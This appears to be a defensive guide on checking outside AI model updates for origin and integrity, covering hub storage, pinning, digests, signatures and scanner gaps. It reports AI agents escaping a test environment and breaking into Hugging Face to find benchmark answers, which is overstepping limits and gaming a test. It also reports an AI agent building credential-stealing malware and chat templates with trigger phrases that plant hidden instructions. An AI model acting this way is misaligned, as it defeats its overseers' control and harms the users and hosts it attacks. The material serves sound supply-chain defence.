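# Checking AI model updates from outside suppliers: origin, integrity and proof of receipt

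## How a model update reaches the organisation that runs it

An AI model is stored as a set of files. The largest hold its weights, the numbers that training produced, and smaller ones hold the settings and text-handling rules that software needs to run it. Developers revise their models often, and an update is any new version of these files. Many organisations run models that somebody else trained, so their updates come from outside, and they have to decide whether a new version is what it appears to be before they use it.

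The publisher is the person or organisation that releases a model and its updates, and the deployer is the organisation that receives the model and runs it. An open-weight model is one whose parameter files others can download and run. Deployers usually fetch these files from a hub, also called a repository, which stores and distributes model files. Hugging Face is the best-known hub, and the chip maker NVIDIA runs another, called NGC. If a model is vendor-hosted, the deployer only sends requests to it over a network interface and never holds the files.

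Updates deserve separate attention from the first download. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a language model into 32 stages, one of them for updates. It treats updates separately because they spread automatically, often without manual review, so a malicious one can arrive through a channel that the deployer already uses.

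### From the publisher's storage to the serving machine

The publisher of an open-weight model uploads an update from its own machines through an account on a hub such as Hugging Face. The files can be large: Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters came to 131 GB in 30 files (Hugging Face, 2024). Hugging Face's *Xet is on the Hub* (2025) describes a newer storage system in which the publisher's upload program cuts files into chunks of about 64 KB and bundles these into blocks of about 64 MB. The hub checks the account's credentials, and the blocks are stored in Amazon's S3 storage service. The repository keeps only a short pointer for each large file. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer includes the file's size and its digest, a fingerprint computed from the file's bytes.

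To download the file, the deployer's client program queries the hub's store and receives an ordered list of chunks with short-lived links to them. It fetches the chunks and joins them in order. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires the client to reject data that unpacks to the wrong length, which catches a truncated file but not a substitute of equal length. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains that the client can also recompute the digest of the whole file and compare it with the expected one.

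Deployers often get a model's files from someone other than its publisher. Publishers typically release weights at full precision, and members of the public convert them into quantised copies, which store the parameters at lower precision to make the model smaller and cheaper to run. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) counted about 180,000 repositories with files in GGUF, the dominant format for such copies, on Hugging Face in April 2026. Whoever makes a copy controls everything that goes into it. A model can also appear on more than one hub. For example, NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* page in the NGC catalogue carries a configuration file for a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed.

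Large deployers may download a model once and distribute it within their own network. *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads* (Madduri, 2026) gives the example of 200 machines that each need a 130 GB model. Separate downloads would pull 26 TB from the hub. With Dragonfly, an open-source distribution system, one machine downloads the model and the 200 share pieces of it among themselves. The same arrangement works on networks without internet access, where staff load the first machine from a connected staging area. The machines that run the model then have no contact with the hub, and a bad copy on the first machine spreads to all of them.

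In the last stage of delivery, the model reaches the machine that will run it. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, calls this stage "the least-engineered path in the stack". Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of machines. Usually, each time the platform starts another copy of the model, a start-up program downloads the weights by name from a storage bucket or a hub without verifying them. This download happens after the cluster's own admission checks have finished.

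The model that a name refers to can also change. On Hugging Face, a branch name such as "main" points to a commit, which is one exact state of the repository. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* explains that a download by branch name moves the local reference to the latest commit. If the publisher posts an update on Tuesday, a server that started on Monday and one that starts on Wednesday to handle extra traffic can run different models under the same name, although nobody at the deployer decided to update.

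| Stage | Who controls it | What that party could change |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's storage and hub account | The publisher, and anyone who obtains its credentials | Any file, before outsiders have a copy to compare |
| Hub | The hub's operator and its storage and delivery suppliers | Stored files, the names that point to them, and the digests on display |
| Converted or republished copy | Whoever made the copy | Every file in the copy |
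| Network connections | Carriers, and anyone who can insert a machine on the route | Data in transit, if the connection lacks protection |
| Mirror or cache | The deployer's platform team, or an outside operator | Which version the serving machines receive |
| Serving machine | The deployer's operations staff, and other software with access to the disk | Files that have already passed a check |

Gan and Ghodsi (2025) present *Sentry*, a system that checks models as they load. They consider attackers on the connection into or out of the hub, inside the hub, or on the user's storage, but assume that the publisher's signing process is secure. A deployer has to make the same assumption, because a file altered before the publisher signs it will still have a valid signature.

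### What a release contains

One release of Kimi-VL, a model that handles images and text, consists of 22 files on Hugging Face. Seven hold weights, five are Python programs, and the rest include configuration, generation settings, tokenizer files and a chat template. Changing any of these can affect what the model does.

The weights matter most and are the hardest to examine. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, contrast them with scripts and templates, whose behaviour a reader can work out from the contents. Weights encode behaviour in learned numbers, and inspection alone does not reveal it. Many deployers also load an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on top of the base weights. A malicious adapter can change the model's behaviour while the base weights stay the same (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*,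 2026).

Configuration files set the model's structure and how it generates text. Some also have a field that names a repository or path from which the loading software fetches further files. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes how an attacker can edit that field to redirect users to a malicious model.

The tokenizer converts text into the numbered units, or tokens, that the model processes. It reserves some numbers for markers, such as the one for the start of a user's message. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) explain in *Nameless Tokenization* that the model responds to these numbers, so an altered tokenizer could change which parts of a conversation the model treats as instructions.

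A chat template is a short program that arranges a conversation into the format the model learned in training. Model families use different markers, and a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones, according to Hugging Face's documentation. To test what a hostile template could do, Fogel and colleagues altered only the templates of eighteen models, a change that a check of the weights alone would miss. The altered templates inserted hidden instructions whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message. Average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present, and they measured no loss when it was absent.

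Some releases also depend on code that comes with the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came without a chat template, as a contributor noted in *Add chat_template.jinja*, a proposed change on Hugging Face. Its prompt format is defined in a Python file that the standard software uses only if the deployer allows remote code. With that permission, an update can run new code on the deployer's machine as well as change the model's answers.

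### Digests, signatures, certificates and encrypted connections

A hash function takes data of any length and produces a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba5fb0a30e, while the digest of "Hello", which differs by one byte, begins 185f8db32271fe25. Changing one byte in a 130 GB release likewise changes its digest. No publicly known method can practically produce a different file with the same SHA-256 digest, so if the file that arrived has the same digest as the file the publisher released, the two files are identical.

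Getting the second digest from a trustworthy source is the hard part, because an attacker who can replace a file on a server can often replace the digest displayed beside it.

A digital signature lets the recipient detect a swapped file. The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. Signing software combines the private key with the file's digest to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the file. Without the private key, an attacker who swaps the file cannot make a new signature that passes the check.

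An impostor can create a pair of keys too, so the deployer still needs to know who owns the public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. It comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that checks such claims and whose certificates the deployer's software already accepts. The deployer then relies on the authority's care as well as the publisher's.

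TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol used by web addresses that begin with "https". The server presents a certificate for its domain name and proves that it holds the matching private key. Both sides then agree on temporary keys, which they use to encrypt the data and detect any changes made in transit. TLS is the main defence against interception, or a man-in-the-middle attack, in which somebody reads or changes the data while the sender and receiver each believe they are talking directly to the other.

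TLS protects a file only while it travels over a single connection. A TLS download from a hub shows that the bytes came unaltered from the hub's server, but not who uploaded them or whether anyone changed them in storage. The next transfer, such as from a cache to a serving machine, needs its own protected connection. A signature can travel with the file, so the deployer can check it after the last transfer.

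### Spoofing, tampering and repudiation

Security engineers often sort threats with STRIDE, Microsoft's acronym for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling there, paired each threat with the property it violates. Disputes over whether an update is genuine mostly concern spoofing, tampering and repudiation.

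| Threat | Property it violates | What the deployer must be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Did this update come from the publisher whose name it carries? |
| Tampering | Integrity | Are these exactly the files that the publisher released? |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | If somebody later denies having sent, approved or received this update, can we prove otherwise? |

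Microsoft's documentation defines spoofing as using another person's login details. Shostack's broader definition, "Impersonating something or someone else", fits model updates better because an attacker may impersonate the publisher's account, the hub's server or the update itself.

Repudiation, the least familiar of these threats, means denying that one sent or received something. In Microsoft's example, a customer signs for a parcel, which gives the vendor evidence of delivery. With model updates, a publisher might deny releasing a version that caused damage, or a deployer might deny receiving one that fixed a known fault. TLS is little help in such a dispute because both ends of the connection hold the same temporary keys, so either could have fabricated a record of the data that passed between them. The publisher's signature on the update is better evidence of release, provided nobody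 has stolen the signing key. But it doesn't show that the deployer received the update, so the deployer has to sign something too.

### Downloaded files and vendor-hosted models

A deployer that downloads a model can compute the digest of every file and repeat the check at any time. A deployer that uses a vendor-hosted model has only a network address, a model name and the replies. The vendor controls every stage of the path up to its own server, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that these vendors can change the served model unilaterally.

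TLS lets the deployer confirm that it has reached the vendor's server and that nobody altered the reply on the way, but it doesn't identify the model that produced the reply. To identify the model, the deployer depends on the vendor's statements, the contract, and tests that might reveal a change in behaviour.

An open-weight model is vendor-hosted if the deployer pays another company to run it. The publisher's digests may be public, but the deployer has no files to compare with them.

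### Origin, integrity and safety

Origin is about who released an update, integrity is about whether the files are the ones that party released, and safety is about how the model behaves. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. An impostor's model can arrive intact, with a digest that matches the one on the impostor's page. An unaltered model from the right publisher can still give dangerous answers, because of a mistake in training or because somebody poisoned the training data.

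Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They place integrity under AI security, which protects systems from attack, and reserve AI safety for whether systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values. Digests and signatures belong to security, and they cannot establish how a model was made. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can repeat a training run and get the same weights bit for bit, so a matching digest does not show that the publisher used the procedure it describes. Model cards, the descriptions that accompany models, do not establish this either. OWASP, a software-security foundation, warns in its guide *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* that model cards "offer no guarantees on the origin of the model".

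A deployer that has verified the signature and every digest therefore still needs to test the new version on its own work. Testing does not replace the signature check, because the altered templates Fogel and colleagues built behaved normally until the trigger phrase appeared.

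## How false and malicious updates have reached users

Attackers can get a harmful model onto other people's machines in several ways, depending on what they control. An impostor may register a name that resembles a known publisher's, or take over a name its owner has given up. Someone who gets into a real publisher's account can post under the correct name, and someone who gets into the model hub may be able to change any publisher's files. An attacker can also publish a model without impersonating anyone, wait for people to download it, and then post a harmful update.

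Only some of these are strictly attacks on updates. A lookalike name mostly catches people who are fetching a model for the first time or looking for a new release they have heard about. An abandoned name is more dangerous to existing users because their software already contains it. The cases below include both real attacks and demonstrations by security researchers.

### Lookalike names

In May 2026 an impostor ran a Hugging Face repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The impostor copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to the real model card. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the description differed from the original in one place, where it told users to run a start-up file. On Windows, that file downloaded and ran a program that stole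 saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that downloaded the program had a name suggesting that it verified a checksum.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. The download count therefore gives little idea of how many people ran the file. Popularity is also poor evidence of origin, because fake accounts can push a copy to the top of the trending list within a day.

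Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. Some of the accounts that had liked it also followed an account called anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical loader on 24 April. One was named DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the other five had "GGUF" in their names, as many quantised copies do. Users expect such copies to come from unfamiliar accounts, so an unknown name is less suspicious than it would be on OpenAI's own model.

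The loader fetched its commands from an outside web page each time it ran, so the attacker could change what the loader did without changing the repository or the digest of any file in it.

A lookalike can also deceive a company's own staff. In one exercise, employees uploaded private models to a Hugging Face organisation that they thought was their employer's but that a researcher owned. The researcher could read and change all of these models, and replaced one with a version containing malware.

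### Abandoned names

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model name, as in "AIOrg/Translator_v1". Saraf and Balassiano (2025) reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after an author deleted an account, anyone could register the account name, create a model with the old model name and upload different files. Software that requested the original model by name would then download the new files.

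Saraf and Balassiano work for Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They describe two ways an account name can become free for anyone to register while users' software still refers to it. In the first, the author deletes the account along with its models. Downloads then fail until somebody registers the name again, so users at least have a chance to notice.

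The author may also transfer the model to another account before deleting the old one, for example after one company buys another. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing software keeps working and its owners have no reason to change it. If a stranger then registers the deleted account's name, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the stranger's files, with no interruption for users. A deployer can check for this risk in advance by looking for models that Hugging Face redirects to a different author and whose old author's account no longer exists.

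Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms whose catalogues let customers run models from Hugging Face. In each catalogue they found several models whose authors had deleted their accounts. Vertex AI still marked these models as verified, meaning that Google had checked they could run there. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a backdoored model under the original model's name. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container running the model, which had limited reach inside Google's cloud. They did the same on Azure AI Foundry with another deleted account name and obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the backdoors after each demonstration.

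The platforms approved models by name, and the files behind a name could change later. The same weakness exists beyond the two catalogues. Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to models by names open to re-registration. Kaggle, a Google-owned site that also offers models from Hugging Face, listed several more. An organisation can therefore depend on an abandoned name through a catalogue or software without ever visiting Hugging Face.

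Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. A daily scan could still miss an account name that was deleted and re-registered between two scans. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no fix by either company, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed. They advise deployers to pin each model to an exact revision, keep their own copies of important models, and search their code for model names, including in default settings and comments.

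### A real publisher's account

An attacker who obtains a publisher's password or access token can post a false update on the publisher's real page, next to its earlier releases. The update appears under the publisher's real name, so users cannot detect it by checking the name carefully.

In 2024, HiddenLayer demonstrated a related attack on a Hugging Face service that converted models to Safetensors. This format is designed to prevent models from running code when software loads them, which older formats can allow. The service had an automated account that could send the converted files to a model's owner as a proposed change. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how an attacker could take over the service by giving it a malicious model to convert. The attacker could then use the service's account to propose changes to any repository on the hub, and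 could replace models that other people submitted for conversion. An owner would still have had to accept a proposed change, but it would have come from the account Hugging Face used to offer safer versions of models.

Publishers can also lose their credentials through a failure at the hub. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reported that Hugging Face had detected unauthorised access to secrets in Spaces, the part of the site where users build and share AI applications. These secrets are the passwords and tokens that the applications use to reach other services. If a stolen token had permission to upload models, the thief could have posted an update as its owner, even though the owner had stored the token where the hub told users to store it.

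### The hub itself

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had done it. The agents were looking for answers to a security benchmark they had to pass, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), which also gives these dates.

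Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had verified that its own container images and published packages were clean. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. It revoked the affected credentials and recommended that users replace their access tokens as a precaution.

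A fuller account followed on 27 July. According to a summary by the security company Elastic, the only customer content that the agents had accessed was five datasets with solutions to security challenges, and Hugging Face still had no evidence of tampering with other models or packages. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the agents had also reached an internal database, secrets, production clusters and a small set of source code repositories. They were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days.

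Deployers need to know whether any model changed during those days. Hugging Face's answer is reassuring but rests on its own investigation. Dubach notes that the company found no unauthorised software change that shipped, which does not establish that the agents were unable to make one. The agents were looking for test answers, but an intruder who wanted to alter a popular model might have used the same access to try to do so.

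A deployer that had recorded the digests of its models before 9 July could download those models again and compare digests to find out whether they had changed. A deployer without such a record would have only the digests that Hugging Face displayed after the break-in, which the intruder might also have changed.

### Models that the attacker publishes

On 26 November 2026, a security project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported that five were malicious, all in the GGUF format. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by the following day. The title's figure for victims is an upper limit, because it counts downloads and one person can download a model more than once.

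Two accounts uploaded the five models. One of them, Mir2k, uploaded two "uncensored" models on 22 and 24 November, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Each file contained a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely, hidden in a part of the file that model-running software never reads. The program did nothing by itself, and the models worked normally.

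On 26 November the account changed both chat templates. The new templates instructed the models to begin every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if a user copied and ran it. Users had received the harmful files up to four days earlier. Testing either model on 25 November would have produced ordinary answers, but repeating the test after the update would have revealed the command at once. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker hiding a program in a model file and activating it through a later template change.

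In *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the news site ThreatRoundup reports that the two models from Mir2k were downloaded 1,488 and 458 times. It adds that copies from before 26 November contain the malware but not the template that activates it. If a deployer had stayed on such a copy, the malware would have remained on its disk without being activated.

The other account, timdedid, published three models with 482 downloads between them. Their templates had a trigger phrase, which ThreatRoundup identifies as "What is". When a user's message included the phrase, the template added a false system instruction that did not appear in the chat window. The instruction was to download and run a script, which the model could do if it was running as an agent with command-line access. Fogel and colleagues had tested hidden instructions of this kind in the laboratory,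 and timdedid published models containing them on a public hub. These models are more dangerous than the Mir2k models in one respect, because no person has to copy a command.

All five models were still online on 27 November. Faisal reported that Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day, but one copy was still available on Ollama, another model download service. Removing a model from a hub does not remove the copies that deployers already hold. Deployers can check those copies with gguf-radar, a tool published by Düzgün that finds hidden data and suspicious templates without running the model and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Ordinary antivirus software does not detect the program in one of the two Mir2k models because the attacker compressed it.

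In the same week, the software security company JFrog found malicious models made by an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. On 24 November a new account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", whose name suggests an adjusted version of Meta's Llama. Its files held a program that stole credentials instead of model weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it and posted the agent's own keys to Hugging Face. JFrog used this data to identify the agent as ARTEX, an AI system for offensive security work, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

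Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published "mistral-7b-utterance", which had no weight files. Hugging Face showed no warning. The scan that the model evaded checks for dangerous content in pickle files, an older format for weights, but the harmful part was in accompanying code, which runs only if the deployer allows remote code. The program searched for settings that ThreatRoundup interprets as pointing to one platform for serving models. If so, it was aimed more at organisations that run models than at hobbyists.

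Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims. Two of the repositories were finished malicious models, nine were experiments on how software loads tokenizers, and two were for storing stolen data. The agent was not a formidable attacker, since it leaked its own keys and was caught within a day. But it took only an afternoon to get from its first attempt to one that triggered no warning, and somebody else could repeat the method under another name with few resources.

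### How rare confirmed cases are

Confirmed malicious models are a tiny share of what the hubs hold, though the share depends heavily on what the scanner counts. Malspark's five malicious models come to one in about 655,000 repositories. All five were GGUF models, but most of those repositories hold no GGUF files. Faisal reports 226,310 GGUF repositories in the scan, which gives a fairer rate of one in about 45,000.

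Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a tool that loads and runs each model in isolation and records what it does to the system. They ran it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. They also cite earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who searched model files for suspicious code.

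| Scan | Models examined on Hugging Face | Malicious models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 226,310 repositories with GGUF files | 5 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Ali and Case, uploads from March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Zhao and colleagues, earlier | More than 705,000 | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |

Many models that scanners flag are not attacks. In 2024 JFrog flagged roughly 100 uploads to Hugging Face, and most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, according to HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024). Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 as real-world malware, or one in about 52,000 of the models they examined on Hugging Face. That is close to Malspark's rate for GGUF files, but the two scans looked for different things and the similarity may be chance. One of the two malware models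 had gone undetected for three days and had 108 downloads when Ali and Case found it.

These counts include only what the scanners could find. Ali and Case ran four existing scanners on their 41 malicious models. ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. PickleScan is the one Hugging Face uses in its own checks. Ali and Case's own tool reports a model only if it does something harmful while being observed, so it would probably miss a file like Mir2k's, whose hidden program never starts when the model runs. None of the scans would count a model that somebody had trained to give bad answers.

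The counts also exclude abuse of the hubs that doesn't involve models. For example, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes pages that steered visitors towards password-stealing malware.

The risk per download can be higher than the low rate per repository, because attackers choose names that people are searching for. The false Privacy Filter was at the top of the trending list. A deployer that takes updates from a few established publishers will rarely meet the kind of model these scans find. It is more exposed to an abandoned name, a stolen account or a break-in at the hub, and scans of uploaded files provide almost no evidence of how often those happen.

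### Which checks would have stopped each case

The table below compares the cases against four checks. Pinning means accepting only one named revision or digest. For signatures, we assume that honest publishers sign their releases. A freshness check refuses any release older than the publisher's newest one. Scanning looks for harmful content in the files or harmful behavior when they run.

Pinning protects a deployer that already has a good copy, but it does not help a deployer choose its first copy. Signatures work well against impostors but fail when the publisher is the attacker. Mir2k, for example, could have put valid signatures on its own models. A deployer can reduce that risk by accepting signatures only from a short list of publishers it has reason to trust.

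Freshness checks would have stopped none of these attacks, since nobody passed off an old release as a new one. In the Mir2k case, insisting on the newest version would have brought in the harmful template. Scanning is the only one of the four checks that works against models that were malicious from the start, and its results depend on the tool. Refusing to run remote code would have been more reliable than any of the four against the AI agent's second model.

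| Case | Pinning | Signature | Freshness | Scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name: false Privacy Filter | No: the deployer would pin the false copy | Yes, if the deployer required OpenAI's signature | No | Possibly: the loader was an ordinary script in the repository |
| Abandoned name: demonstrations on Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry | Yes, if the deployer had pinned the original | Yes, if the deployer had the original author's key | No | Possibly |
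| Trusted account: demonstration with the conversion service | Yes, until the deployer moved to the altered revision | Only if the owner noticed the change before signing it | No | Possibly |
| Hub: July 2026 break-in, with no altered model found | Would reveal changes to files whose digests the deployer already held | Would reveal files changed after signing | Would matter only if an intruder served old releases | Possibly, if the deployer ran the scanner itself |
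| Attacker's own models with a later update: Mir2k | Partly: blocks the new template, but the pinned file already holds the malware | No | No: the newest version was the harmful one | Yes with gguf-radar, but antivirus software misses one of the two |
| Attacker's own models: timdedid | No | No | No | Yes, with a tool that examines templates |
| Attacker's own models: the AI agent's uploads | No | No | No | Unreliable: "mistral-7b-utterance" drew no warning |

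## Pin each update to exact files and decide when to move on

The files behind a model's name can change because the owner posts an update or because a stranger takes over the name. A deployer can keep such changes out by pinning one exact version until somebody decides to move to another.

### Names, branches, tags and commits

A request to Hugging Face can include a revision as well as the model's name. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the revision can be a branch, a tag or a commit identifier, and without one the download command takes the latest commit on the branch "main". A branch moves to a new commit every time the publisher posts a change to it. A tag is a label, such as "v1.0", that the publisher attaches to one commit, but anyone who can write to the repository can delete the tag and attach the same label to a different commit.

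A commit identifier always refers to the same files because Git, the version-control system that Hugging Face's repositories use, computes it from the names and contents of all the files, along with details such as the author and date. For a large file, Git uses the pointer that contains the file's digest, so a change to that file also changes the identifier.

Bandit, a tool that looks for security mistakes in Python programs, has a rule, described in *B615*, that accepts only a commit as the revision for a download. It warns if the download gives no revision or uses the branch "main" or a version tag. The commit identifier must be the full 40 characters, because the shortened seven-character form does not work, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*.

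A deployer that pins only the commit still relies on the hub to send the right files. The download program requests the files that belong to the commit but does not repeat Git's hash calculation, so an intruder in control of the hub could send other files under the same identifier. To detect this, the deployer also needs its own record of each file's SHA-256 digest to compare with the files it receives.

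### Pinning a model on Hugging Face

1. Choose a commit from the repository's history and copy its full identifier.
2. Run the download command with its dry-run option, which lists the files and their sizes without fetching them. The repository for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 26 files, including the same weights in several formats. A deployer that needs only the Safetensors copy can leave out the rest, including the less safe formats.
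3. Download the files with the commit identifier as the revision. Hugging Face's program saves them in a folder named after the commit, so staff can see which one they received.
4. Check the files for damage. Open Skill Index's *Skills hf-cli* lists a command, "hf cache verify", that compares a downloaded revision with its checksums and can report missing or extra files.
5. Compute the SHA-256 digest of every file and save the results as a manifest, a list of all the files in the release with the digest of each. Keep the manifest somewhere that a person who can change the model files cannot reach.
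6. Configure the serving software to load the model from the local folder, and block its access to the hub.

Downloading the whole release at once is safer than letting the serving software fetch files as it needs them. According to a 2026 answer in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, Hugging Face's function for downloading a whole repository looks up the commit once and uses it for every file. Functions that fetch single files do not always do this. If the publisher posts an update between two requests for "main", the deployer can end up with a configuration from one version and weights from another.

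An attacker can exploit the gap between checking a model's files and loading them. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image-generation models, is supposed to refuse custom code unless the user has allowed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported that the library checked the configuration in one request and loaded the model in another, about 0.3 seconds later. An attacker who changed the configuration between the two requests could run unchecked code. If both requests had specified the same full commit identifier, they would have used the same configuration.

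Many models also have parts that the software loads separately, and a pin on the weights may not cover them.

| Part | Why a pin on the weights can miss it | What to pin |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | A separate instruction often loads it, with its own revision setting | The same commit as the weights, unless the publisher specifies another |
| Custom code | The configuration can point to code in another repository | The commit of the code's repository |
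| Adapter | It usually has its own repository and publisher | The adapter's own commit and digests |
| Base model under an adapter | The adapter's configuration may give only the base model's name | The base model's commit and digests |

Custom code is the most dangerous part to leave unpinned. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends loading models with custom code from a specific commit in case the code has changed. One pin may not be enough, though. vLLM's *dynamic module* shows that in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the function that loads custom code has separate "revision" and "code_revision" settings. A deployer that sets only "revision" could have fixed weights but changing code. Copying the code into the local folder and loading it from there avoids the problem.

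### How often models change in place

The largest counts of changes to released models are from before 2025. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues examined the histories of 52,227 language models in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024). They counted 524,419 changes to weight files, an average of 12 for each model that had any. A large model can have its weights in dozens of files, so one new version may count as many changes. They also report that 33% of models had such changes, but their other figures imply more than 80%.

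Users had little chance of noticing these changes from the models' names, because only 6.64% of the names included a version number. Even those numbers were little help in judging an update, because Ajibode and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of change in major and minor versions.

Release tags were even rarer. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) found them on only about 550 of the 380,000 models on Hugging Face in November 2023, or roughly one in 700. The paper's examples of changes include new settings for OpenAI's CLIP tokenizer and rewritten code for running a compressed version of the Chinese model ChatGLM2. A deployer that watched only the weights could miss both changes.

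Hugging Face has grown more than eightfold since then, so we can't infer the current rate from these counts. But they show that publishers have routinely replaced files under the same name, and that deployers could rarely have pinned to a tag even if tags were permanent.

### Copying and comparing a new release

When a publisher posts an update, the deployer should download it to an internal store without changing the running version. Serving machines should be able to read from this store but not write to it. The store also ensures that the deployer still has a copy if the publisher deletes the model. It needs only one copy of files with the same digest, which saves space. For example, a new chat template for a 131 GB model adds only a few kilobytes.

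Comparing the new manifest with the old one shows which files the publisher added, removed or changed. Staff can then read the differences in the configuration, tokenizer settings, chat template and code line by line. This would have exposed the command in Mir2k's altered templates. Staff should also check the differences against the publisher's announcement. If the publisher announced only a documentation fix but the chat template also changed, they should ask why before going further.

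Nobody can check a model's weights by reading them, but software can list the name, shape and number format of each block of parameters. Castaño and colleagues used this kind of information to compare successive releases of 27 models. A deployer can do the same to find out whether an update changed the model's structure. Comparing the parameter values can then show whether the publisher retrained the whole model or altered only a few blocks. Neither comparison shows how the model's behaviour has changed.

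### What file scanners miss

The next step is to scan the files for harmful code. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploads and shows a combined label, but a "Safe" label can be wrong. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found six ways to run code through Keras, a framework for building models, and Skops, a library for saving and sharing them. Several weeks after the flaws became public, they uploaded an example of each to Hugging Face, with its permission and without trying to disguise the harmful code.

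| Uploaded files | Harmful? | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|
| Two Skops models | Yes | Safe |
| A pickle file with a Skops file extension | Yes | Unsafe |
| Two Keras models | Yes | Unsafe |
| A third Keras model | Yes | None, because one scan never finished |
| Keras models with a harmless custom function | No | Unsafe |
| Keras models without custom functions | No | Safe |

The two Skops models went undetected because none of the scanners supported that format. One scanner reported "No issue" and another "not a model", and Hugging Face combined these results into "Safe". PickleScan relied on the file's extension, so it flagged a malicious pickle file with a ".pkl" extension but called the same file "not a pickle" when the extension was ".skops". The false alarms are also a problem, because staff who often see warnings about harmless models may start to ignore the warnings.

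A deployer should therefore find out which formats its scanner supports and treat any other file as unscanned. Running several scanners helps because one may catch what another misses. Even together they may miss harmful code, and they cannot detect harmful behaviour a model learned in training. For that reason, the first machine to load a new release should have no passwords, customer data or internet access.

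### What behavioural tests can establish

Testers next run the new version on examples of the deployer's own work. This can reveal faults unrelated to malware, such as worse answers in one language. A clean result is stronger evidence when testers run more tests.

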